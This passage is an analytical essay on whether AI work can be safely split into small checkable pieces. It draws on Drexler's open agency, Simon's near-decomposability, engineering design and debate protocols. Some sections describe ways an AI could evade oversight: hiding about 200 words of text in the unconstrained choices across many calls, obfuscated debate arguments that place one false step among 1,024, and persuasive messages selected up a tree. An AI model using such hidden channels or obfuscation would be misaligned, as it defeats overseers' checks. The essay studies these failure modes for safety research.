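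Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argued in 2016 that people would turn tool AIs into agents even if tools could do the work. He reasoned that a system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so in business or war it loses to one that acts by itself. He also thought that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run learns faster than one that can't. These arguments suggest that a less careful competitor might finish before a decomposed system does, but they don't imply that the decomposed system must fail at a given task.

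### Services and open agencies

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, has made the fullest case that powerful work does not need one mind. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from how people develop AI now, through research and development that produces systems for particular tasks. He expected this process to automate more and more of its own steps until it could supply almost any service on request, including the development of new services. General intelligence would then be spread over a large collection of products. Some of these products would be agents, but progress would not depend on them. By the time anyone could easily build an agent that rewrites itself, the world would already have superhuman abilities without it, and so would have little use for it.

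In 2023 Drexler described how such systems might carry out a single large undertaking as an "open agency", which he contrasted with a unitary agent that makes its own plans and acts on them. Suppose a government wants a vaccine factory. Several generative models receive the goal as a prompt and write different plans, most of which will not be used. Other models criticise and compare the plans and help people choose one. Separate agents then build the factory in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results and the planners revise the plan. Drexler thinks unitary agents are fine for driving a car or playing a board game, where one person does the job and decisions have to be fast. Building a factory or developing a drug already involves many skills over a long time, and he sees no gain in merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one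 opaque process.

In this arrangement the goal is written down where everyone can read it. People can change it by putting a new goal in the next prompt, without having to persuade the planner to accept the change. An agent that has to finish a wall by Friday within a fixed budget has little reason to collect more resources than the wall needs. A later essay, *The Platform*, divides large projects into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, which gives some natural places to split the work.

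Drexler added that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Any role in an open agency could go to a model of any ability. This is his answer to the algebra workers, since the planner that invents the training method can be competent in calculus and much else. His proposal is also quite different from a tree of tiny calls, because it limits what each system may do and how long it may take, but not how capable it may be. If he is right, people can divide authority over a world-changing project among many systems, while the hardest thinking may still happen inside one very capable model.

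One commenter on Drexler's post, *The Open Agency Model*, questioned how much the division achieves, since developers could also give a unitary agent time limits and a budget and make it write out its plans. The commenter also thought that reading a plan was not enough in either design, and that overseers would need to examine the model's internal activity during planning to find out whether it meant to deceive them. The first point is fair, because Drexler compares an agency that has every precaution with an agent that has almost none. Separate roles still add something, because the critic is not defending its own plan.

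Splitting up a project also requires turning a broad aim into narrow tasks. *Book Review* (2019), the Slate Star Codex blog's essay on Drexler's report, discusses the worry that AI services will be better at objective targets, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as improving the world. "End the acute risk period" is a vague target. Drexler leaves the translation to people with AI advisers, so his design needs a human integrator who can recognise the right plan among many persuasive ones. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic reader, lists other questions that he says little about, including when people would want agents despite having powerful alternatives. Ngo, who opposed Yudkowsky on planning, wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler, that the ideas were important but that he doubted many of the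 conclusions.

### Soares's dilemma

Soares gave the best-known objection to Drexler in his 2022 review of safety proposals. He was replying to an imagined Drexler, and warned that this version might misrepresent the real one. If developers split AI into sealed-off services, he expected that either the services would miss "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them would have enough general intelligence that developers would still face the whole alignment problem. He saw the plan as an attempt to avoid the hard problem by having people and narrow AI perform the pivotal act. When Bensinger read a draft and asked about Drexler's idea of a special language for the components, Soares added that systems without such barriers would improve fast enough to end the world before people and their sealed-off services could save it.

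When a commenter put the dilemma to Drexler, he replied that his argument for using superhuman systems safely had never assumed that their intelligence must be limited. He therefore accepts that one of the services may be extremely capable. He denies that this brings back the whole problem, because he thinks that dangerous ambitions come from open-ended goals and that a bounded task doesn't supply one. Soares's second possibility is only as bad as he says if very high ability tends to produce long-term goals even when the task is short. The two disagree about this, and describing the division of roles in more detail will not settle it.

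Another reply accepted even more of the objection. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad proposed a process in which one stage builds a formal model of the world and a later stage searches for a plan. A sealed-off system with "enough AGI" in it would do the searching, and mathematical checks against a formal specification would keep it to its purpose. He thought most of the necessary science was already known and superhuman ingenuity was needed mainly in engineering. A critic answered that the central difficulty is building a system that comes to understand a great deal that its makers don't, in whatever field the task requires, and does not kill them. By March 2024, davidad considered the draft largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British government research funder ARIA, though he still counted that programme as an open agency.

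Yudkowsky could believe that fairly weak systems might be kept from cooperating against people, but he asked Drexler what such systems could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that they could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks, and that he would use them to build defences everywhere before any hostile system was ready. Whatever later systems planned would then, he argued, have limited effect. He called this bolting the table to the floor, in answer to Yudkowsky's talk of flipping it. The plan requires the defenders to have a head start. One reader of the 2019 report had asked where that would come from, since anyone with access to such services could immediately use them to build an agent. Another commenter guessed that finding a composite system first would take a hundred times the resources that developers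 were putting into integrated ones.

Drexler has kept to his position as AI has advanced. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which he wrote after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, points out that systems with many components have become dominant, as he expected, and extends the open agency to the case where every role has superhuman ability. His main evidence still comes from human projects. Nobody understands everything about a spacecraft, and no single agent controls the whole project, yet spacecraft reach the Moon. This example refutes the strict claim that one mind must hold every detail, but not the weaker claim that a few people who have spent years on the project must understand how the main parts affect each other.

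Yudkowsky's own preference is closer to specialization than his challenge suggests. He told Drexler that, for designing nanotechnology, he would rather build one AI that thinks about nanotechnology and a single use for it, and never about people, other AIs or its own design. If it began to think about minds, an alarm would sound and the developers would abandon that whole line of research. He still expected the attempt to fail, but thought it safer than a group of AIs trained to detect each other's lies, which would have to be good at thinking about deception. The specialist would work on the whole of one engineering problem and know as little as possible about anything else. A commenter doubted that this could work, because designing the technology needed for a pivotal act might require thinking about the people who would use it or try to stop it.

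## When a design problem can be split and when it cannot

Whether someone can work on one part of a project and ignore the rest depends on the project as well as the worker. Two people can design a kettle and a toaster for the same kitchen without meeting, but anyone designing the left half of a zip needs to know the design of the right half.

A graph can show where a project can be split. Each dot is a design choice, and a line joins two dots if the best setting of one choice depends on the setting of the other. The project splits cleanly wherever a cut crosses few lines. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an exploratory essay, points out that the possibilities in two independent subproblems add up instead of multiplying. It also notes that the problem, not the person splitting it, determines which choices are independent.

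### Rooms and cubicles

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at the same temperature.

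Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Over a short time, each part behaves almost independently of the others, and over a long time, the others affect it only in aggregate. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, a single reading describes the room well enough to predict how it affects the rest of the building. A good subtask interface similarly uses a few numbers to represent everything that happens inside the subtask.

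Simon admitted that only a tiny share of all conceivable systems have this property, but he thought such systems were common in nature because they are easier to build. He told a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long as Hora (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). A short AI call is like a watchmaker who is certain to be interrupted, so its work survives only if it leaves behind a stable unit.

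Simon also found an exception in the economy. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them, so he had to treat consumption separately. Design choices that affect everything in this way make a problem harder to split.

### Counting the trials

Suppose a design involves twenty yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, trials. But if the choices fall into four blocks of five, and choices in different blocks don't interact, each block has only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Four workers can search one block each, for a total of 128 trials.

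This works only if each worker can tell how well their own block is doing. Simon gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the average falls to 500. The dials turn independently in both cases, but the burglar needs the clicks to find each dial's setting separately.

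If w more yes-or-no choices affect every block, the workers have to search their blocks again for each setting of these shared choices, so the split search takes 2ʷ × 128 trials. With three shared choices, that is 1,024 trials, which is still easy. With twenty, it is about 134 million. This is far fewer than the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) trials needed to test every combination of all forty choices, but the problem is no longer small.

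The integrator could instead settle the shared choices in advance, which brings the search back to 128 trials. But if only one setting of the twenty shared choices allows a good design, a random guess has about one chance in a million of being right. To do much better than that, the integrator must understand how those choices affect every block, which means doing the hard part of the design before giving the workers their easy tasks.

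Treewidth measures how far a graph is from one that splits easily. To find it, one sorts the dots into overlapping bundles and arranges the bundles as a tree. Every pair of linked dots must appear together in some bundle, and all the bundles that contain a given dot must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bundle, in the arrangement that keeps the largest bundle as small as possible. In the example, each bundle contains one block and all the shared choices, so it has 5 + w dots and the treewidth is 4 + w. If a search works through the bundles in turn, the number of steps doubles with each unit of treewidth but grows only in proportion to the number of bundles.

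How hard a problem is to split therefore depends much less on its size than on how its choices are linked. A chain of a thousand two-option choices, each linked only to its neighbours, has a treewidth of 1 and can be solved in about 4,000 steps by comparing the four combinations at each link. A square grid of 900 choices has a treewidth of 30, so it is hard to split even though each choice is linked to at most four neighbours.

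### Two teams stuck on A

Counting trials assumes somebody tries every combination. Designers usually start with something that works and keep the changes that improve it, and splitting can cause a different problem for them.

Suppose two teams each choose between standard A and standard B. If both choose A, the product earns 10. If both choose B, it earns 12, and if they differ, it earns nothing. Both teams currently use A. Each team tests switching to B alone, sees earnings fall from 10 to 0, and correctly rejects the change. They never reach 12, because both would have to switch together and neither team has the job of proposing that.

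The teams can also keep switching without ever matching. If one team uses A and the other uses B, each can see that it would help to match the other. If both switch at the same time, they still differ, and the next day they do it again. Taking turns prevents this, but the teams may then settle on A and be stuck at 10.

Biologists and management researchers describe such cases as landscapes. Each possible design is a point, its neighbours are the designs that differ from it in one choice, and its height is how well it performs. The both-A and both-B designs are separate peaks with a valley between them. The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model generates landscapes whose ruggedness can be adjusted. A design has N choices, and each choice's contribution to performance depends on its own setting and those of K others, with a random value assigned to each combination of settings. When K is 0,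 there is a single peak, and any series of improvements leads to it. When every choice depends on all the others, the average number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1), which is about 50,000 for twenty choices.

*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) used a landscape of this kind to test what happens when designers split a problem in the wrong places. Each design had thirty yes-or-no choices in five true modules of six, with strong links inside each module and a few weak ones between them. The simulated designers didn't know the true modules and divided the choices into anywhere from one to thirty modules. In each period, every module's team picked one of its choices at random and changed it if that improved the module's own score. A random starting design scored about 0.5.

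After 100 periods, designers who used the true five modules averaged 0.680. Those who kept everything in one module had reached only 0.663, because they could try just one change per period, but they kept improving slowly and reached 0.685 after 1,000 periods. Designers who used thirty modules stopped making progress by about the tenth period and fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575, because each team kept making changes that looked good locally but spoiled another team's work. Small errors in the number of modules did little harm, since three or six worked about as well as five.

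Ethiraj and Levinthal concluded that designers who don't know the true structure should err on the side of integration. But when simulated firms only copied whole modules from each other, without making their own changes, splitting too finely did less harm than splitting too coarsely. When firms did both, splitting too finely again did more harm. The simulations used random landscapes, so the exact scores mean little for any real project. But a plan that uses huge numbers of very small calls, each judged only on its own piece, resembles the thirty-module case unless the calls receive information about their effects on each other.

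### How engineers design a wing

Air pressure bends an aircraft wing, and the bending changes the pressure. Engineers handle such problems with a general method called multidisciplinary design optimization. In *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization*, Martins and Lambe explain that the structural engineers need only the loads on the wing's surface, not the movement of all the air around it, and that they send back the wing's bent shape. Both calculations are very complicated, but little information has to pass between them.

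Engineers usually run the two programs in turn. The aerodynamics program calculates the loads on an unbent wing, the structures program calculates how far those loads bend it, and the aerodynamics program then recalculates the loads for the new shape. The cycle repeats until the answers stop changing. Suppose the first loads lift the wing tip by 10 cm, and each centimetre of bend adds enough load to lift it by another half centimetre. The successive answers are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 cm, approaching 20.

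On a wing that sweeps backwards, bending reduces the load. In an extreme case, each centimetre of bend might reduce it enough to lower the tip by 1.2 cm. The answers then go 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9 cm, moving further each time from the correct one, about 4.5 cm. Engineers can fix this by moving only part of the way to each new answer. If they start from zero and move 30% of the way each time, they get 3, 4.0 and 4.4 cm, and soon reach the correct answer. But if each centimetre of bend adds more than another centimetre, this doesn't help, because the real wing would keep bending until it broke.

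*Development of a Fully-Coupled Harmonic Balance Method and a Refined Energy Method* (2021) reports a case of this kind in vibrating turbine blades. With one approximation of the air's forces, the exchange between the fluid and structural calculations didn't converge in a reasonable number of rounds. It converged with a damping factor of 0.3, after 62 hours on ten processor cores.

The number of exchanges depends on how closely the two sides interact. *Computational study of airfoil stall flutter Limit Cycle Oscillations* (2025) simulates a wing section twisting back and forth in the air. At each step of simulated time, the two programs exchange loads and motion until the calculated motion changes by no more than 0.0001 between rounds. *An efficient application of Bayesian optimization to an industrial MDO framework* (2020) describes a slower cycle at the aircraft maker Bombardier. One stage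 adjusts the wing's outline, twist and thickness for aerodynamics and structure together, and the next refines the shape of its cross-sections to reduce drag. The engineers repeat the two stages until the design settles.

However, two programs can give consistent results for a badly designed wing. An aerodynamics team working alone will spread the lift along the wing to reduce drag, without accounting for the weight the structure could save if more of the lift were near the fuselage. A structures team working alone won't size the wing so that it bends into a good aerodynamic shape. Like the two teams on standard A, both teams can do their own parts correctly and still miss a better design.

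*Coordinating integration of multidisciplinary design analysis and optimisation codes* (Rutten, Etman and Warmer, 2026) describes the same trade-off in the design of stellarators, fusion reactors in which twisted magnetic coils confine a hot gas called plasma. Designers traditionally choose the best shape for the plasma first and then look for coils that can produce it. Sometimes no good coils exist for that shape, and they have to start again. A newer method optimizes both together with the same physical models. It finds better designs but takes more computation.

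Engineers can also keep the disciplines separate and add a coordinator. In collaborative optimization, the coordinator proposes values for everything the disciplines share, and each discipline looks for a design that matches those values as closely as possible. *Bayesian Algorithm for Collaborative Optimization with Application to Aircraft Design* (2026) uses this method to reduce the fuel burn of a transport aircraft, though with a very simple wing made of a few flat panels and a hollow beam.

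Martins and Lambe say that engineers split these optimization problems mainly because of how companies organize design work. Engineering groups may be far apart, communicate rarely and want to keep control of their own methods. Rutten and colleagues note that solving the whole problem at once seems to take less computation in most applications, and that splitting is most useful where authority over decisions should stay divided. People who want to split AI work for safety also care about dividing authority, so they should expect splitting to take more computation for them too.

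According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the cost and time of reopening earlier decisions discourage feedback between disciplines in ordinary sequential design. AI calls may have an advantage here, since rerunning a call is usually much easier than having a department redo six months of work.

### Molecular machines

Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act would require molecular engineering. Drexler has long argued that people could do this kind of engineering in modules, and his 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes machines with very small gears and bearings made of stiff, densely bonded material. Simon's figures for the strength of chemical bonds show why stiffness might help keep modules independent. Breaking a typical covalent bond, in which atoms share electrons, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 10, and the attraction between neighbouring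 molecules is weaker still. If strong bonds keep each part in shape and only weak forces act between parts, each part should behave in the machine much as it does alone.

Drexler also argued in a 1981 paper that engineers don't have to predict how every natural protein folds, because they can choose to build only proteins whose folding they can predict. This qualifies the idea that nobody can choose where a problem splits. The interactions in a given design are fixed, but many designs may serve the same goal, and engineers can choose one with fewer interactions, though it will often be heavier or perform worse. For example, in a fusion design program that Rutten and colleagues examined, the model of the magnet coils uses a worst-case neutron dose entered by the user instead of a dose calculated by the model of the shielding. Designers can therefore change the shielding without recalculating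 the coils, as long as the real dose stays below that limit.

The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that chemistry doesn't allow this kind of separation. In his view, a reaction depends on the movements of all the atoms around it, so a machine that builds molecules would have to control all of them at once, and there is no room for that many tools. Drexler and his colleagues answered that ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, do precise chemistry in a very small space without gripping individual atoms. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build molecules, but evolution produced them without dividing the design work into modules, so they are weaker evidence that engineers could divide it.

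Soft molecules are a harder case for Drexler. The many weak forces that fold a protein only slightly outweigh its tendency to unfold, often by just 5 to 15 kilocalories per mole, about as much as one hydrogen bond. A small change or a new neighbour can therefore spoil the whole shape. The forces between parts are about as large as the margin that keeps a part working, as if the walls between Simon's rooms were no thicker than the partitions within them. The first machines would probably have to use soft molecules, because nobody has the tools to assemble stiff ones.

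Chemists already use modular design for some molecular structures. The pairing rules of DNA let them design hundreds of short strands that assemble into a planned shape. Protein designers use separate programs in turn to design the backbone, choose the sequence and predict the fold. Modular design therefore works for some molecules, but most of these structures do much less than the machines in Drexler's book, so they don't settle the larger dispute.

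Experiments could settle much of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. Researchers could measure parts separately, predict how they will behave together, and test those predictions by building larger and larger assemblies. If the predictions stay accurate as the number of parts grows, Drexler is right about that kind of machine. If each larger assembly forces researchers to redesign finished parts, Smalley's side is closer to the truth. But these tests would not cover how the machine interacts with the air, water, dust and living things around it.

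### Finding where to cut

In the worked examples, the designers knew which choices belonged to each block. If they know only that twenty choices form four blocks of five, there are 488,864,376 possible ways to divide them. This is more than 400 times the number of designs, so trying every split would take longer than testing every design without splitting.

A better method is to test for interactions directly. The team starts with one complete design, changes each choice alone, and then changes each pair together. If the effect of changing two choices together differs from the sum of their separate effects, the two interact. This takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 trials, and adding the 128 trials for the blocks brings the total to only 339. It would also uncover the problem with standards A and B, because the team would test both changes at once. But it can miss interactions that appear only when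 three choices change together. It also requires a working design that can be tested safely hundreds of times, which a team building the first molecular machine or the first safe superhuman AI does not have.

When a complete computer model exists, people can find the interactions by reading it. Rutten and colleagues did this for PROCESS, a program that designs whole fusion power plants. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help write software that lists which parts of the program exchange data. They arranged the result in a table called a design structure matrix, which contains the same information as the graph of dots and lines. The table showed three tightly connected groups, for plasma physics, coils and the rest of the plant, with little information flowing back from later groups to earlier ones. Reorganizing the calculation around these groups cut the number of model runs by 20–50%.

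The table also had gaps. For example, the part of PROCESS that sizes the vacuum pumps took no input from the parts that deal with the plasma's exhaust. Software can list the connections in a program, but only someone who knows the physics on both sides can notice that one is missing.

For a new design, there may be no program to read. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote an account of Intel's Itanium chip, on which up to 500 people worked in separate groups without knowing exactly how their pieces would fit together. When a manager first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Intel solved this with a new manufacturing process, but when the engineers then began speeding up slow signals, a change to one module could disrupt the work of several hundred people. Although they were experts on a kind of product that Intel had made for decades, they still learned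 how the modules were connected through the problems that came up.

Fundamental research may be impossible to split into subtasks. When Scott Garrabrant was working on a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, he first looked for systems that each had one desirable property. He then found systems with several, and finally one, logical induction, that had them all. Dividing the goal helped him search, but logical induction doesn't have a separate part for each property, so nobody could have assigned the properties to different workers and combined their results.

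## Whether checking every part checks the whole

Even when a task splits cleanly and every worker does their piece correctly, the pieces can add up to something that no worker would have agreed to. Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept this, but they disagree about how hard it would be to combine well-behaved parts into a well-behaved whole.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The replies are fluent, so the room as a whole seems to understand Chinese, though nobody in it does. Yudkowsky took the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" from this experiment and applied it to Christiano's one-day workers, who would phone each other with questions without any of them having any idea of the overall picture.

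He objects that a worker's good intentions can only affect what the worker understands. If the room orders dinner, the person inside can't make it order their favourite dish, because they don't know which symbols refer to food. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because a person allowed to replace a harmful symbol still couldn't tell which symbols were harmful, just as the bank tellers can't refuse a money launderer they can't recognise.

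Another critic of Christiano's scheme pointed out that whether a small task is harmless often depends on the larger one. A worker told only to drive someone to a meeting can't judge whether it matters if the car hits a pigeon, which might be common or the last male of its species. The worker needs either the full context or instructions covering every trade-off that might come up. Giving everyone the full context defeats the purpose of small calls, and nobody knows how to write such instructions. Withholding context makes sabotage harder, but it also makes problems harder for a well-meaning worker to notice.

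Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, in which some process searches hard for results people don't want. He planned to start with weak agents that do no such searching internally, combine them in ways that add ability without harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could together carry out a harmful search, and that the scheme would then leave the original problem unsolved. His safety claim therefore depends partly on his capability claim. If a group can only invent something like Hessian-free optimization by running a larger mind's program, the group can't invent it in the way Christiano considers safe.

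### A Rubik's Cube program with a hidden extra

Yudkowsky's "X-and-only-X" problem is that a check can show that an AI's work does X without showing that it does nothing else. Suppose developers ask an AI for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can test it by scrambling a thousand cubes and counting its moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals, and it would still pass every test. The developers want a program optimized to solve cubes and do nothing else, but they have no simple way to score that. A careless team can train on the cube score alone. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a careful team's project.

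Splitting a task into small pieces leaves less room for hidden additions, but it still leaves some. Most useful outputs involve choices the task leaves open, such as the names in a program or the order of its steps. If each call leaves ten yes-or-no choices open, a thousand calls leave 10,000, enough to encode about 200 words of text. A checker that only confirms that each piece meets its specification will ignore these choices. The calls could all use the same code without communicating, because they run the same model.

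An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, since it would have only that person's properties. But Yudkowsky warned that an imitation just good enough to fool a human judge gives no protection against anything the judge can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and proposed informed oversight. An overseer smarter than the agent would get some insight into the agent's thinking, perhaps by sharing part of its network, and could then tell when the agent had chosen an action for its bad side effects. Developers would also look for situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly, or for proof that there were none. He considered both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

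Informed oversight is more demanding than reading each short answer, because the overseer has to understand the AI that produced the answer as well as the answer itself. The smarter overseer would be an amplified group of earlier, trusted models. Christiano expected the gap between the overseer and the new model to stay small, since people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before they attempt one with an IQ of 200. But oversight has to work in every round. If each of twenty rounds has a 1% chance of missing a hidden aim in the new model, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Later overseers might catch the problem, but only if the aim hasn't corrupted them too.

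### The most persuasive of a million messages

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a large tree can go wrong even if every worker in it is honest. Suppose a worker near the bottom is asked a question about pumps but sincerely comes to believe something much more important. The worker replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know it, and adds an argument. If the next worker up finds the argument convincing, they pass it on. Most such messages will go no further, but if a tree has a million workers at the bottom and one in 10,000 sends such a message, about a hundred will be sent. A worker who receives two of them has to choose which to pass on. The messages that reach the top are therefore the most persuasive ones, and their persuasiveness depends only partly on whether they are true.

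In an extreme case, each worker forwards the more convincing of two replies. After 20 levels, the person at the top receives the most convincing of 1,048,576 messages. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve and is unrelated to truth, this message will typically be nearly five standard deviations more persuasive than average. The person at the top may never have had to resist a message that persuasive.

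Training can create the same pressure. Suppose a person asks many copies of a model for plans and stops as soon as she sees one she likes. Distillation then trains the next model to quickly produce plans she will like. After several rounds, the model may become very good at winning her approval, even if no one intended it.

The cryptographer Wei Dai doubted how much of this applied to HCH. Economists attribute many failings of real organisations to their members' conflicting interests, and he pointed out that HCH consists of copies of one person and has unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing. He added that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers out of habit, which helps those answers get passed further up the tree. Dai's objection is a good reason not to assume that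 HCH would fail as companies do, but the selection argument doesn't depend on conflicting interests.

The force of this argument depends on what workers can send each other and how often tests correct their mistakes. In the tree that judges logical formulas, every reply is "true" or "false", which leaves no room for persuasion. If workers can run experiments, the results will eventually contradict a false but attractive idea. Another participant suggested giving 90% or even 99% of the tree's work to monitoring and training the other workers, but Wentworth thought that designing good monitoring was about as hard as the alignment problem itself. The argument is therefore serious for alignment research, where messages are long and decisive tests are rare, but has little force for verified software.

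### Debate and random checks

Persuasive errors would be less dangerous if somebody had a reason to expose them. In the debate format that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs take turns making short statements, and a person decides which AI was more truthful and useful. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that uses a library of ready-made code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

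Without an opponent, the judge would have to choose what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of 1,000 requirements, a single random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the problem, and checking 100 different requirements finds it only 10% of the time. Extra checks also make the judge more likely to reject a correct schedule. If the judge wrongly reports a problem in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule has only a 37% chance of passing 100 of them. An opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it, so the judge needs to make only one check.

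Some problems allow a quick check of the whole. Zhang and colleagues mention computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds's test of the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The checker multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed answer by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. If even one entry in the answer is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so ten tests all miss the error less than once in a thousand times. This works because of the structure of matrix multiplication, but in an ordinary written argument, a false step doesn't make the other steps look wrong.

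In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. They found several dishonest tactics and ways to counter them. One tactic was to make only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion. To counter it, they added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could challenge how the claims fitted together. But they found no fix for another tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument.

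### One false step in 1,024

Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks a related statement, A, that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can settle. The argument then has two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two steps is false. If A is false, the first step fails. If A is true, the second step fails, because F is false. Neither debater knows which step is false. The dishonest debater can then defend each step with two more, built in a similar way around new statements that nobody can settle. There are now four steps, and still only one is false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 steps, of which one is false.

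A judge who examines one step at random will find it true 1,023 times out of 1,024. The honest debater may have excellent separate evidence that F is false, but can say only that there is a mistake somewhere and that each step has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. The judge would have to examine 512 steps for an even chance of finding the mistake, or 524,288 steps after 20 rounds of splitting.

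The judge can't reject all long arguments, because an honest argument may also need 1,024 steps. A dishonest opponent can then claim that one of those steps is wrong without saying which. The judge examines a step and finds it true, but would usually find the same in a dishonest argument. In the physics debates, even a partly expanded honest argument had about 30 steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final point to favour the honest side.

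Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some large number X and none above it. To show which claim is false, the opponent would have to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could probably learn to distrust this argument, because a search for factors looks very different from the proof behind the quick test. They found no similar warning sign in the physics problems.

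Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough to survive unless it contains many errors. This greatly reduces the range of problems debate can be shown to handle. The earlier proofs covered everything in PSPACE, but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, they put the limit at a class called MA, which roughly contains the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing everything out may not be practical, because a person may need far more steps than an AI to follow the same reasoning. If the person's steps grew with the cube of the AI's, for example, a thousand steps for the AI would become a billion for the person.

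Amplification has the same weakness. A tree may contain subquestions that the model can't answer, and according to a comment on the *Debate update* post, overseers can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. Recording every step and keeping each one short enough to check therefore protects much less than it appears to. It may protect even less when the checkers are human. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each person judged one step of an argument and the combined verdict was unreliable.

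### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by changing what each debater does. In their version, a prover called Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator called Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim a person can judge directly. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent between rounds or wrong at the end, but only if she predicted the direction of the error.

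Bob no longer has to find the false step in the 1,024-step argument. He starts by saying that F is almost certainly false. When Alice splits it into two steps, he gives each a 50% chance of being true. As she keeps splitting, his estimate that her chosen step is true rises to 75%, then 87.5%, and reaches 1,023/1,024 after ten rounds. These estimates are consistent with each other and with F being false. Alice can beat them only if she knows better than chance where the error is, and she doesn't. She therefore earns almost no points, and she has already lost some by disagreeing with Bob's opening estimate.

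An honest Alice can still win if she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't easily overturn the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, and ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all of 1,024 steps to be correct, a 0.1% chance of error in each can make it almost certainly false.

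The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which helps the safety claim but weakens the capability claim. This also seriously limits its use in molecular engineering. If a machine works only when all its parts work, the argument that it will work is unstable unless the designers add redundancy or independent tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the new method for less exact ones. Barnes said the method didn't solve the examples from her original post. She had wanted a way to tell correct long arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by rejecting both.

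The mathematical guarantee has other limits:

- Bob's extra computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This is a factor of 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure it uses to build that strategy requires the true answers. In practice, training would have to find the strategy some other way.
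- The result is about average performance over many questions. It doesn't ensure that the judge reaches the right answer on any particular one, which matters if the question is whether to go ahead with a pivotal act.
- It relies on human judgement at the end of each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do when people make systematic errors, or when debaters hide information in the subclaims.

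The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

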